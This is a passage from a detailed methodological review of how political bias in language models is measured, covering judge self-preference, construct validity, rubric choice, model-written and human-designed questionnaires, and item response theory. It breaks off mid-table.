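Self-preference depends on what the judge has to assess. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison with human choices, it averaged 5.7 percentage points for overall quality and 5.3 for naturalness, which they describe as their most subjective criteria, but only 1.7 for safety. Part of this gap may arise because people saw no difference in safety between the answers in 94.6% of cases. Still, a judge has more room to favour its own text when a political test involves grading persuasiveness or depth than when it involves only classifying a text as left- or right-leaning, since a model doesn't obviously benefit from labelling its own essay left-wing.

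The effect of self-preference also depends on how the test is structured. In Anthropic's even-handedness test, both answers in a pair come from the same tested model. If Claude as grader favors its own writing equally in both answers, the comparison between them doesn't change. Claude's ranking of two rivals above itself is therefore weak evidence that it has no self-preference, because the test would mostly cancel it out. An uneven bonus could lower Claude's score. For example, if Claude wrote the Democratic essay in its usual style and the Republican one in an unfamiliar style, it might prefer the Democratic essay and grade the pair as not even-handed. OpenAI's test is more vulnerable to self-preference because its grader scores one answer at a time, so any bonus directly affects the score.

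A judge may also treat its own framing as neutral, as in the earlier example of a model that never flags the term "undocumented migrants". This differs from preferring its own work, because a judge could give its own essay a poor mark for quality and still miss the slant. Experiments on medical answers, summaries and story elements do not measure whether a judge misses its own slant.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports the closest test of self-preference on political text. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote 4,800 statements on 24 subjects, including the war in Ukraine and the structure of health care. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, first without a source and then with true and false sources. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every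 combination of writer and judge, and only Mistral and o3-mini agreed slightly more with their own statements.

Every model except o3-mini agreed less with a statement, on average, when told that it had written the statement itself. In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement by Grok in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 50% when it saw no source, and 0% when told that the statement was its own. It explained that the position contradicted the One-China policy, so it was apparently judging the statement against what a Chinese model ought to say.

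A model that agrees with its own statements is consistent, but that does not show slant, because the model might still label every statement correctly as left or right. Germani and Spitale also had no human ratings of the statements to show which judge was wrong.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether judges rate the political slant of their own writing less accurately than that of other models' writing. Among the other political studies, Promptfoo had no human ratings to compare with its models' grades of one another, *PoliticsBench* reports only averages over its three judges, and *Poli-Bias* avoided self-preference without measuring it.

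### A design for a political test

Such a study would need at least three unrelated models, each of which answers the same political questions and judges all the answers. People from both political sides would rate the same texts, with the same instructions, and every judge's scores would be compared with that one set of human ratings. Invented results, with authorship hidden, show what to look for:

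| | Answers by A | Answers by B | Answers by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| Judge A | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Judge B | +15 | +5 | −5 |
| Judge C | +17 | +7 | −3 |

Judge B places every answer 5 points too far right and Judge C places every answer 3 points too far right, so both have only a general shift. Judge A places answers by B and C 5 points too far right but its own 15 points too far right. The extra 10 points are special treatment of its own writing, and they make A and B look equally left-leaning, although people placed them 10 points apart.

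With only two models, the judges' scores would show the total special treatment the judges gave their own answers, but not how much came from each judge. Three models are enough to separate the amounts. The human ratings are still essential for ruling out the possibility that Judge A was the only judge that scored its own answers correctly.

The models should also write essays for each side on request. If Judge A places its own left-wing essays further right than people do, and its own right-wing essays further left, it is scoring its own framing as neutral. If it places both further right than people do, it has a rightward bias when scoring its own writing. Asking the judge separately to rate persuasiveness would show whether it favors its own essays or only misplaces them.

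To test the effect of authorship, each judge would score the answers again with the labels "your own" and "another language model", each true half the time. People could also rewrite some answers in a plain common style, keeping the arguments and the politically loaded terms. Style would be the likely cause if judges then stopped treating their own answers differently; otherwise, the cause would more likely be the arguments or the loaded terms.

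Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 paired observations would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the differences in slant scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect would be a shift of 6 points. Detecting a shift of 2 points with the same probability would take nine times as many observations, or about 1,070 for each judge.

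## What the scores measure

A study like that could show whether a judge rates slant as people do, but not whether slant is the right thing to measure or whether the score also reflects something else, such as how often the tested model refuses to answer. The last two questions concern construct validity, which is how well a score matches the concept it is meant to measure.

### Coverage, agreement and separation

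Researchers can examine construct validity with three questions, the simplest of which is whether the test covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. A test with ten questions about abortion and none about taxes can't support a claim about a model's politics in general. The tasks matter as much as the topics, which is one reason researchers moved from multiple-choice questions to free-text answers.

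It also matters whether different tests of the same concept agree. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) tested language models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and on 48 Swiss national referendums held since 2021. The models had to reply with fixed words such as *Ja* or *Nein*, so a simple program could code the answers without a model judge.

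On the Smartvote questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. On the referendums, most of the eight leading models sided with the centre. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict its referendum votes (the correlation was −0.25), though eight models are too few to settle whether the two are related. The 95% confidence interval, roughly −0.8 to +0.55, rules out a close match between the two tests but not a moderate one.

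The score may also reflect something other than political leaning. Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change. Frequent No votes can look like a move away from the left, because left-wing parties recommend a Yes more often. If a left-wing party backs 30 of the 48 proposals and a centre party backs 20, a model that always votes No agrees with the left-wing party on 18 proposals (38%) and with the centre party on 28 (58%), whatever the proposals are about.

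Refusals cause a different problem, because leaving out models that refuse means the results describe only models that will pick a side when told to. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 84% of the Smartvote questions and 98% of the short referendum prompts in German, so Barmettler left it out of both main results. That was sensible, since a model that doesn't answer has no position to report. Refusal also depended on the prompt, as Gemini refused only 13% of the time when it received the full official text of each proposal.

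### Four meanings of political leaning

Two tests can disagree because they measure different concepts under the same name. Studies of political leaning measure at least four:

- *Forced opinion* is the option a model picks when the prompt demands a choice.
- *Slant of ordinary answers* is the political direction of what a model writes when a user asks for an explanation or a draft.
- *Even-handedness* is equal quality of help for requests from opposing sides.
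- *Perceived slant* is the direction that users see in an answer, which researchers measured by showing answers to more than 10,000 Americans, according to Stanford GSB, Stanford University's business school.

An invented model, tested on the same 20 political issues in four ways, shows how far these can diverge:

| Concept | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opinion | Agree or disagree with a statement on each issue | 16 left-wing choices and 4 right-wing ones, a score of +60 |
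| Slant of ordinary answers | Explain each issue, with trained coders labelling the text | All 20 balanced, a score of 0 |
| Even-handedness | Write a persuasive essay for each side | Equally good essays on 12 issues and a weaker right-wing essay on 8, so 60% of pairs are even-handed |
| Perceived slant | Readers rate the 20 explanations | Democrats average 0 and Republicans +30, a mean of +15 |

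All four results can be correct. The developer may have trained the model to keep its opinions out of explanations, which would account for the gap between +60 and 0. That training may not have made the model equally good at arguing both cases. Republican readers may notice that the left's argument always comes first, a detail the coders' instructions didn't cover.

Which result matters depends on how the model is used. Even-handedness matters to a campaign office that wants help with speeches, while the slant of ordinary answers matters more to someone reading about a tax proposal. Executive Order 14319 makes an exception for partisan judgments that a user prompts, so an opinion that a test forces from a model would be weak evidence that the model violates the order.

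### Three tests from 2026

Three widely reported tests show how much the scores depend on the task. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in the Washington Post in June, tested six models with questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study of perceived slant. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reported in September on texts about Swedish politics. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the work, publicised the results in October. That same month, the research studio Convovo had two models recommend candidates for the American midterm elections.

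| Test | Task | Who or what coded the answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Answer political questions in at most 30 words | A reporter, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for repeat runs | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers; Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% |
| Chalmers | Write texts in Swedish on 107 policy issues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Most models near the middle, Grok 4.3 apart |
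| Convovo | Name one candidate in each of 479 races | A program that matched names, with people reading unclear answers | Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its choices; GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% |

The Washington Post's main result isn't circular, because a reporter read the answers and marked the phrases that supported each side. The Post then asked every question five times to check consistency and had gpt-oss-20b code those answers. The model's coding matched the reporter's in 98% of cases. This checks the model against a human, although it relies on one person's judgment.

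The length limit is a greater concern because a model limited to 30 words may leave out a counterargument that it would include in a longer answer. The score could therefore partly measure how the model shortens its answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers used the same instructions but allowed longer answers.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of exclusively left-leaning answers for the other models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so the gap between Claude and Grok is one answer.

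The Decoder also objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. If a correct statement about the climate counts as left-leaning, a model's score moves left as its accuracy improves. The Post also asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour. That answer counted towards Gemini's 93%, though many people would doubt that it shows neutrality.

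The Swedish test, from Chalmers, has much broader coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 policy proposals from popular online voter guides, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 writing tasks from *IssueBench*. Each task had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 148,302 prompts across six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the texts on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the tested models, so the measurement is circular until two people finish coding a sample of 540 texts, which they had not done when the report appeared.

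The scores run from +2 (support for the proposal as written) to −2 (opposition), so a positive score can reflect either a left-wing or a right-wing position. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. A consistent political view would give these scores opposite signs. The models seem partly to have argued for whatever the prompt proposed. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". In the neutral version, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues.

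Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal. Both are conservative positions, and a habit of agreeing with the prompt can't produce both. This makes the finding that Grok differs from the other models more convincing than the finding that the others are in the middle.

The claim about the middle comes from comparing the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, whose positions the voter guides code as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The average distance between a model and a party ranged from 1.45 to 1.92 points. But a model that wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, so its average distance from any party would be between 1 and 2 points. The published distances are therefore about what a model with no positions would get.

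The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though no model's distances to the parties differed significantly. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. "Without a position" would be a more accurate description of GPT, which wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 issues. As Bruinsma and colleagues point out, a score near zero can also result from texts for and against cancelling out.

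Mistral Large 2512 rejected 83% of the Swiss referendum proposals, but on the Swedish test it wrote mostly one-sided supporting texts on 31 issues and mostly opposing texts on none. The tests also differed in language and proposals, but the model's tendency to vote No clearly didn't carry over when it was asked for an essay.

No language model graded the answers in Convovo's test, so they are free of judge bias. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's report on the test, the question was "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate." The prompt also included an instruction not to hedge or list both sides without deciding. Convovo sent the prompt three times for each race through developer interfaces, with web search on.

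The headline percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), worked through Convovo's published data and found that GPT refused 313 of 1,437 times and Grok 375 times:

| | Answers | Refusals | Choices between the two main parties | Share for the favoured party | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1,437 | 313 | 1,111 | 97.4% Democratic | 75.3% |
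| Grok 4.7 | 1,437 | 375 | 1,038 | 91.7% Republican | 66.2% |

Both denominators are defensible, and the lean is large with either one. The first describes the choices a model makes, and the second describes what a user would receive.

The source of Grok's lean is less clear. In a sample of 30 races without web search, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, but Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. When Convovo switched off search and supplied the candidates' names in all 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441. Grok's Republican choices may therefore come from what it searches for and finds, although supplying the names could also have affected the refusals. Every request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that the researchers could not see.

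Search results may matter in other countries too. Stanford APARC, an Asia-Pacific research centre, describes an experiment during Japan's 2026 election in which five models mostly steered left-leaning voters to the Communist Party. The researchers attribute this to the information the models could retrieve.

OpenAI objected that Convovo had demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to give one. Evidence from real accounts supports this. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers had 160 Americans put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. Two model judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Convovo measured the opinions models give when a recommendation is demanded, so its percentages don't estimate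 how often models tell users whom to vote for.

### What the comparison can't settle

In the headline results of three tests, OpenAI's models leaned left in June, were neutral over the summer and were strongly Democratic in October. The tests used different models: GPT-5.5, a version of GPT Chat Latest from May, and GPT-6.1 Sol. They also differed in country, language, answer length and task. Any of these differences could explain the apparent shift, and the published scores are not enough to separate their effects.

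Grok 4.3 took both the American and the Swedish tests, which removes one of those differences. It gave exclusively left-leaning answers to 40% of the Post's questions but took conservative positions on several Swedish issues. These findings are compatible because the Swedish researchers mainly described how Grok differed from other models. Grok also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test.

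The tests agree on one comparison, that Grok is more right-leaning than OpenAI's model, at least on the issues where the two differed. The coders were a reporter, a Gemini model and a name-matching program, so a bias in one model judge can't explain all three results. This is fairly good evidence about the order of the two companies' models, but it doesn't show how far either is from the centre.

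To find out why the results differ, researchers could test the same models on the same issues using a short answer, a long text and a forced choice, then repeat the test with Swedish issues. If people coded every answer using the same instructions, any remaining differences would come from the models, the format or the country, and researchers could tell which.

### When the rubric decides the result

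A *rubric* is the written standard that a judge applies. It can settle a political question before the judge reads a single answer. Consider three possible replies to a user who has described their politics and asks whom to vote for, graded under three rules:

| Reply | Rule 1: don't refuse | Rule 2: don't take a side | Rule 3: match the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | Fail | Pass | Fail |
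| Compares the candidates evenly | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Recommends the candidate closest to the user's views | Pass | Fail | Pass |

A developer could call any of these rules neutral. A model trained on rule 2 should score well with a judge that applies rule 2, although the same replies would fail under rule 3. As with the OpenAI and Anthropic rubrics, the score measures how well the model follows the developer's policy, not whether that policy is neutral.

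Each of the three rules has serious defenders in the literature or closely resembles one discussed there. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ways to approximate neutrality. One is refusal, which OpenAI's grader counts as bias when the model has no valid reason for it. Two others are "uniform neutrality", giving everyone the same answer, and "reflective neutrality", mirroring the user's own bias. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's test, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations when its memory was on, which is a small bias under uniform neutrality but a small success under reflective neutrality.

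Developers can reply that they have to choose some standard, and that a published one is better than a hidden one. This is a good defence. If a policy forbids unsolicited political opinions and a model almost never offers one, a buyer learns something definite about its behaviour. Critics can also dispute the rule, or apply a different rule to the same answers if the developer publishes those answers. Because Convovo released every answer, for example, 林 could count the refusals that the headline percentages left out. But the defence only supports a claim that the model follows the chosen standard, and a developer that advertises its model as "neutral" is claiming more than that.

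Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully justify the larger claim. They say the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate position is still a position. Staying silent isn't neutral either, since inaction tends to favour the stronger side. An evaluator also can't rely on intentions, which are hidden, or on consequences, which are uncertain. They also give technical reasons, including biases in the training data and in the human judgments used to refine a model.

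Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree. A model can come closer to it without reaching it, so they don't conclude that developers should give up. It is hard to measure the distance to a point that doesn't exist, but their framework partly avoids this problem by giving each approximation its own criterion. For example, researchers can check whether a model gives the same answer to users in liberal and conservative states without locating the political centre. "Reasonable pluralism", which means presenting all reasonable viewpoints, is harder to check, because someone must decide whether an argument for military conquest is reasonable. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge an opposing view, that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values it rests on, such as tolerance.

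The public could help choose which approximation of political neutrality to use. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls for research into which approximations users value. A developer that adopted the public's preferred rule would still be measuring a model's compliance with a rule, but it would not have chosen that rule alone.

Fisher and colleagues' own evaluation has both problems. They decided which approximation was desirable for each type of question, such as refusal for harmful requests and reasonable pluralism for political opinions, and they describe these choices as subjective. GPT-4o then labelled the answers of several models, including its own, and came closest to the desired behaviour overall, with reasonable pluralism in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, and the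 agreement rate was 75%, so the ranking could contain considerable error even if one accepts the rubric.

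## Questionnaires written by models and surveys written for people

Fisher and colleagues needed a model to label free-text answers. A questionnaire with fixed options and an answer key doesn't need a model to grade it, but in some tests a language model writes both the questions and the key.

### When a model writes the questions

The best-known collection of model-written tests comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They used language models to produce 154 sets of test items. For a set on a political view, one model wrote statements that a person with that view would accept or reject. Another model estimated how likely each statement's "accept" or "reject" label was to be right, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident labels. Crowd workers who checked samples rated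 the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

Researchers still use the collection. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 300 of its political examples to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to express opinions its users already hold. The questions in those examples come from a Pew Research Center quiz, and each question follows a profile of a liberal or conservative user.

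*Think Again!* (2025) describes a newer questionnaire that relies more on a model. Llama-3.3-70B wrote about twenty questions on each topic, such as "pro-choice vs. pro-life", and gave each question a polarity, the sign that determines which side an answer supports. An author checked every polarity by hand.

Language models can write good test items. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), which isn't about politics, people rated model-written items as clearer than crowd workers' items and at least about as good as experts'. But raters who look at one item at a time cannot tell whether the whole set is fair to both sides.

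The model that writes the questionnaire selects statements that it classifies as typically left-wing or right-wing, and its labels become the answer key. A simple program then scores the tested model against that key, which makes the score look objective.

Suppose a model writes ten left-wing and ten right-wing statements, and the score is the percentage of left-wing statements that the tested model accepts minus the percentage of right-wing ones. The writer could put the right-wing case as a conservative would ("lower business taxes encourage investment") or as a caricature ("poor people have only themselves to blame"):

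| Right-wing statements | Left-wing statements accepted | Right-wing statements accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a conservative would put them | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +10 |
| As a caricature | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | +50 |

All the labels in both rows are correct, so crowd workers would approve 100% of them. Filtering for confident labels could make the problem worse, because the crudest statements are the easiest to label. To find the error, researchers would have to ask conservatives whether they would say these things.

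### When people and models label the same propositions

A model can also supply the scoring key for questions that people wrote. The Political Compass Test does not publish its scoring, so Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, had people and three language models label the direction of its propositions on the economic and social axes. The models disagreed on five of 120 labels. Agreement between people and models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.726 (90% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.787).

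This is fairly good evidence that the key is not badly wrong. Löhr and colleagues cite 0.67 as the usual threshold for robust agreement, although Krippendorff recommended 0.8 and accepted 0.667 only for tentative conclusions. If the labels were split evenly between two sides, an alpha of 0.726 would mean labellers differed on about 14% of them, compared with about 4% among the models. The models therefore seem to have agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, as model judges often do.

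All three labelling models also took the test. On the economic axis, which runs from −1 (right) to +1 (left), they averaged +0.89, while the other five tested models averaged +0.72. This gap could arise if a model's answers fit its own labels especially well, but with so few disputed labels, the effect can't have been large. DeepSeek-R1, which did no labelling, also scored as far left as any of the labelling models.

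We also learn little about the propositions themselves from this agreement, because people and models can agree that a statement is right-wing even if few right-wing people would put it that way.

### Keys that do not come from a model

Instruments made for people offer several ways to keep models out of the key:

| Instrument | What the tested model answers | Who decides which side an answer supports |
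|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Questions about values that people in many countries have answered | The researchers who use the survey |
| Wahl-O-Mat | Statements about current issues in a German election | The parties, through their official positions |
| Voting records | Bills and court cases | The legislators and judges who voted on them |
| Political Compass Test | 62 general propositions | The test's owners, who keep the weights private |

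Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education developed the Wahl-O-Mat to help voters compare their views with those of the parties. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put its 38 statements for the 2024 European election to five open models. When prompted in German, Llama 3 70B matched the Greens at 88.2% and the far-right AfD at 21.1%. The researchers did not have to decide what counts as left-wing, because the parties had stated their own positions.

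*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters by giving the models the same bills, court cases and survey questions those people had answered. The method places those who often vote the same way close together. It derives the direction of each bill, case or question from who took which side, so neither a researcher nor a model has to label it.

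That method can only show whose votes a model's answers resemble. A model that rejects most proposals, as Grok and Mistral did in Barmettler's referendum test, would end up near whichever legislators voted No most often.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the Political Compass's secret scoring key from 372 random sets of answers submitted to the website. The reconstruction predicted positions that weren't used to build it to within about 0.003 points, on axes that run from −10 to +10. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis, 43 count towards the social axis, and one, about restricting monopolies, counts towards neither.

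A fixed key removes the judge's errors from the equation for a score, both its general shift and any extra shift for particular models. The remaining errors come from the questionnaire and from how a model responds to it.

### Forcing an answer

The Political Compass has four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts that pushed models to pick an option. They then tested ten models without that pressure. Four of them, including three versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers for any model was 75.8%.

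Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. Only 6% were refusals, while 63% argued for both sides and 22% argued for one side. Röttger and colleagues conclude that if a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is a poor basis for claims about the model. This is persuasive for claims about ordinary use, but a forced answer still validly measures forced opinion, as with the candidates that models named in Convovo's test.

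Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its economic position moved from 1.5 to 3.2 points left of centre. The move across both axes was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. Across ten versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

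The researchers also asked for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the free-text version. No proposition changed in the opposite direction, so the multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes were from a left-leaning answer in multiple choice to a right-leaning one in free text. The questionnaire therefore made GPT-3.5 look further left on economics than its longer answers did.

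Refusals create another problem for trackers that publish regular scores. The website Tracking AI, run by the television producer Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the Political Compass test every day. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site marks the refusal but scores the chatbot's most recent recorded answer. A chatbot that has stopped answering can therefore keep the score of an older version.

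### Two questionnaires, two rankings

Most of these problems could affect any multiple-choice test, but some are specific to the Political Compass. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that the test's developers have published little about how they wrote or tested it. The test also includes loaded propositions and irrelevant ones, such as one about astrology. Faulborn and colleagues compared it with political items from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used and documented for decades.

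Two of the researchers labelled the political direction of 89 statements from the two sources by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. Each statement had three versions: the original, a rewording and a political opposite. The researchers put each version to 11 models with ten ways of asking for a response, making 30 variants per statement. The opposites guard against models that agree with everything, because agreeing with both a statement and its opposite cancels out.

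GPT-4, one of the tested models, wrote the rewordings and opposites. Faulborn and colleagues handled this circularity well. One of them checked all 178 new statements and found two errors, which GPT-4 then corrected. They also repeated the analysis with statements written by Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4's scores changed by less than 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the largest change for any model was 0.15.

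No model was clearly right-leaning on either questionnaire. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left, while their base models were close to the centre. But the Political Compass exaggerated the overall lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of three smaller models.

In the researchers' example, GPT-3.5 agreed with both a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support and a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although many people hold both views.

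The models' rankings also differed between the two questionnaires. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings pair by pair, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.6 on the cultural one. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, 8 pairs changed order on economics and 11 on culture. The rankings are clearly related, but which of two models appears further left could depend on the questionnaire.

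### Wording, language and format

*Navigating the digital spectrum* uses 300 test variants to show which features of a test move the scores of newer open models. Changing only the language often shifted a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Qwen models scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis when allowed to reason before answering, although those runs also used different generation settings.

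The order of the options can matter much more. On the social axis, agreement pushes the score one way for 31 propositions and the other way for only 12, so a habit of always choosing the same option does not cancel out. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would land 4.36 points from the centre even if it ignored the propositions. The researchers prevented this by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results.

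Even with these precautions, the larger models leaned left. About 71% of the economic answers from Gemma 3 27B, the largest Google model in the study, leaned left, compared with 50% expected by chance. The smallest Gemma model scored 50%, so its position near the centre is not a sign of moderation. The larger models' lean is therefore unlikely to be just a product of formatting.

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. All five were economically left of centre in every language. Their ranking was much less stable, with four or five of the ten pairs of models switching order between English and another language, depending on the language and the axis.

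The models also moved in different directions. From English to French, GPT-3.5 went from 5.7 to 0.9 points left of centre, while GPT-5.2 went from 5.7 to 7.4. A language correction that worked for one model would make the other's score less accurate. Some of the reversals mean little, since GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.064 points apart on the social axis in English.

A poor translation could produce such shifts, so the researchers repeated the test with machine translations. Of the 13 shifts that did not depend on a few particular questions, 12 remained. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Weeber and colleagues, who gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice tools in five languages and found few significant differences. Language effects may therefore be larger with the Political Compass than with questions about specific policies.

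*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass by citing Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on many tests. The results above mostly support this limited claim. But many of those tests share a forced-choice format, and agreement on direction does not show how far a model leans or which of two models leans further.

### What an item measures in people and in models

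Tests made for people are based on evidence about people. If people who want higher taxes on the rich also tend to vote for left-wing parties, a question about such taxes helps place a person on the political spectrum. It may not help place a language model.

*Measurement invariance* means that an item measures the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against evaluating AI with human tests, calls it a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. A simple model of one answer shows what has to stay the same:

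answer = starting level + strength × leaning + noise

A question's starting level is the answer expected from someone with no political leaning, and its strength is how closely answers follow political leaning. If either differs between people and models, the same answer can indicate one leaning in a person and another in a model.

A left-wing statement might have answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For people, the starting level is 0 and the strength is 0.02, so a person with a leaning of +50 answers +1. If a tested model has a true leaning of +20 and a tendency to agree that adds 0.6 to every answer, it answers 0.02 × 20 + 0.6 = +1. Using the values for people, the test places the model at +50.

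Balanced wording can correct this error. On a right-wing statement of equal strength, the same model answers −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, which counts as a leaning of −10 on the test. The average of +50 and −10 is +20, the true value. This is why Faulborn and colleagues' use of political opposites is helpful, and why the uneven wording of the Political Compass's social propositions is a weakness.

Balance does not help if the link between an item's answer and political leaning differs in strength between people and models. Suppose a developer has trained its models to reject any statement that favours rule without elections. In people, the answer to such a statement helps to separate democrats from authoritarians, but these models would all reject it whatever they wrote about policing or censorship. The strength of the link would be zero, and the item would only show that the training had worked.

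Some models may have almost no political tendency on many items. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' answers to political surveys could become statistically random once corrected for the position of the options. In such cases, a score reflects the questionnaire's layout more than any political tendency.

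The voting-record method has the same problem. It would place a legislator and a model side by side if they voted identically, even though the legislator may have opposed a bill because of party discipline or a deal on another bill, while the model responded only to the text in its prompt.

### Leaning or avoidance

A model may also avoid taking a side. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) separates avoidance from leaning with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimates the properties of questions and respondents together. The researchers wrote 105 statements on American social and economic issues, which eight experts and peers reviewed. Six models responded to each statement 105 times in free text. Two were standard versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model, and the other four were copies they had trained to be liberal or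 conservative.

The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids a statement. In its usual form, the equation is:

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a side, β is the level of θ at which it avoids this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates evasive models from the others. With α = 2 and β = 0, a model with θ = 1 avoids the statement 88% of the time, and one with θ = −1 avoids it 12% of the time. The second stage estimates political leaning using only the remaining answers.

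The standard version of ChatGPT avoided taking a side in 92.55% of its answers and the standard version of Llama in 55.02%. Their trained copies did so in 0.42% to 12.56% of answers. Both standard models fell between their liberal and conservative copies on the leaning scale. Wachter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies made standard models look more ideological than they are by forcing them to answer.

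The avoidance result is convincing for these two models, which are now old. It is consistent with the many invalid answers that GPT models gave when nobody forced them to choose. The conclusion about leaning is weaker because ChatGPT's position is based on the 7.45% of answers in which it took a side (about 820 of 11,025), and these may not be typical of the rest.

An answer that avoids a clear position can still be slanted. In the sample that Röttger and colleagues read, 22% of the answers that picked no option also argued for one side. A two-stage test would count many of these answers as avoidance and miss their slant.

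Another weakness of the scale is that its ends depend on the copies trained to be liberal and conservative. The researchers checked those copies partly by using GPT-4 as a judge and partly by coding the answers themselves. They knew which outputs to expect when they did the coding. If the conservative copy were more extreme than the liberal one, a model halfway between them would lean right.

### Where the judge returns

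The models in Wachter and colleagues' study answered in free text, so the researchers used another language model, Mistral Small, to convert the answers into options. They asked it only how strongly each answer agreed with the statement. The key then determined whether agreement was left-wing or right-wing. They chose this design to avoid the circularity of having a model judge political bias.

Other studies that collect free text do something similar:

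| Study | What converts text into an option | Check on the conversion |
|---|---|---|
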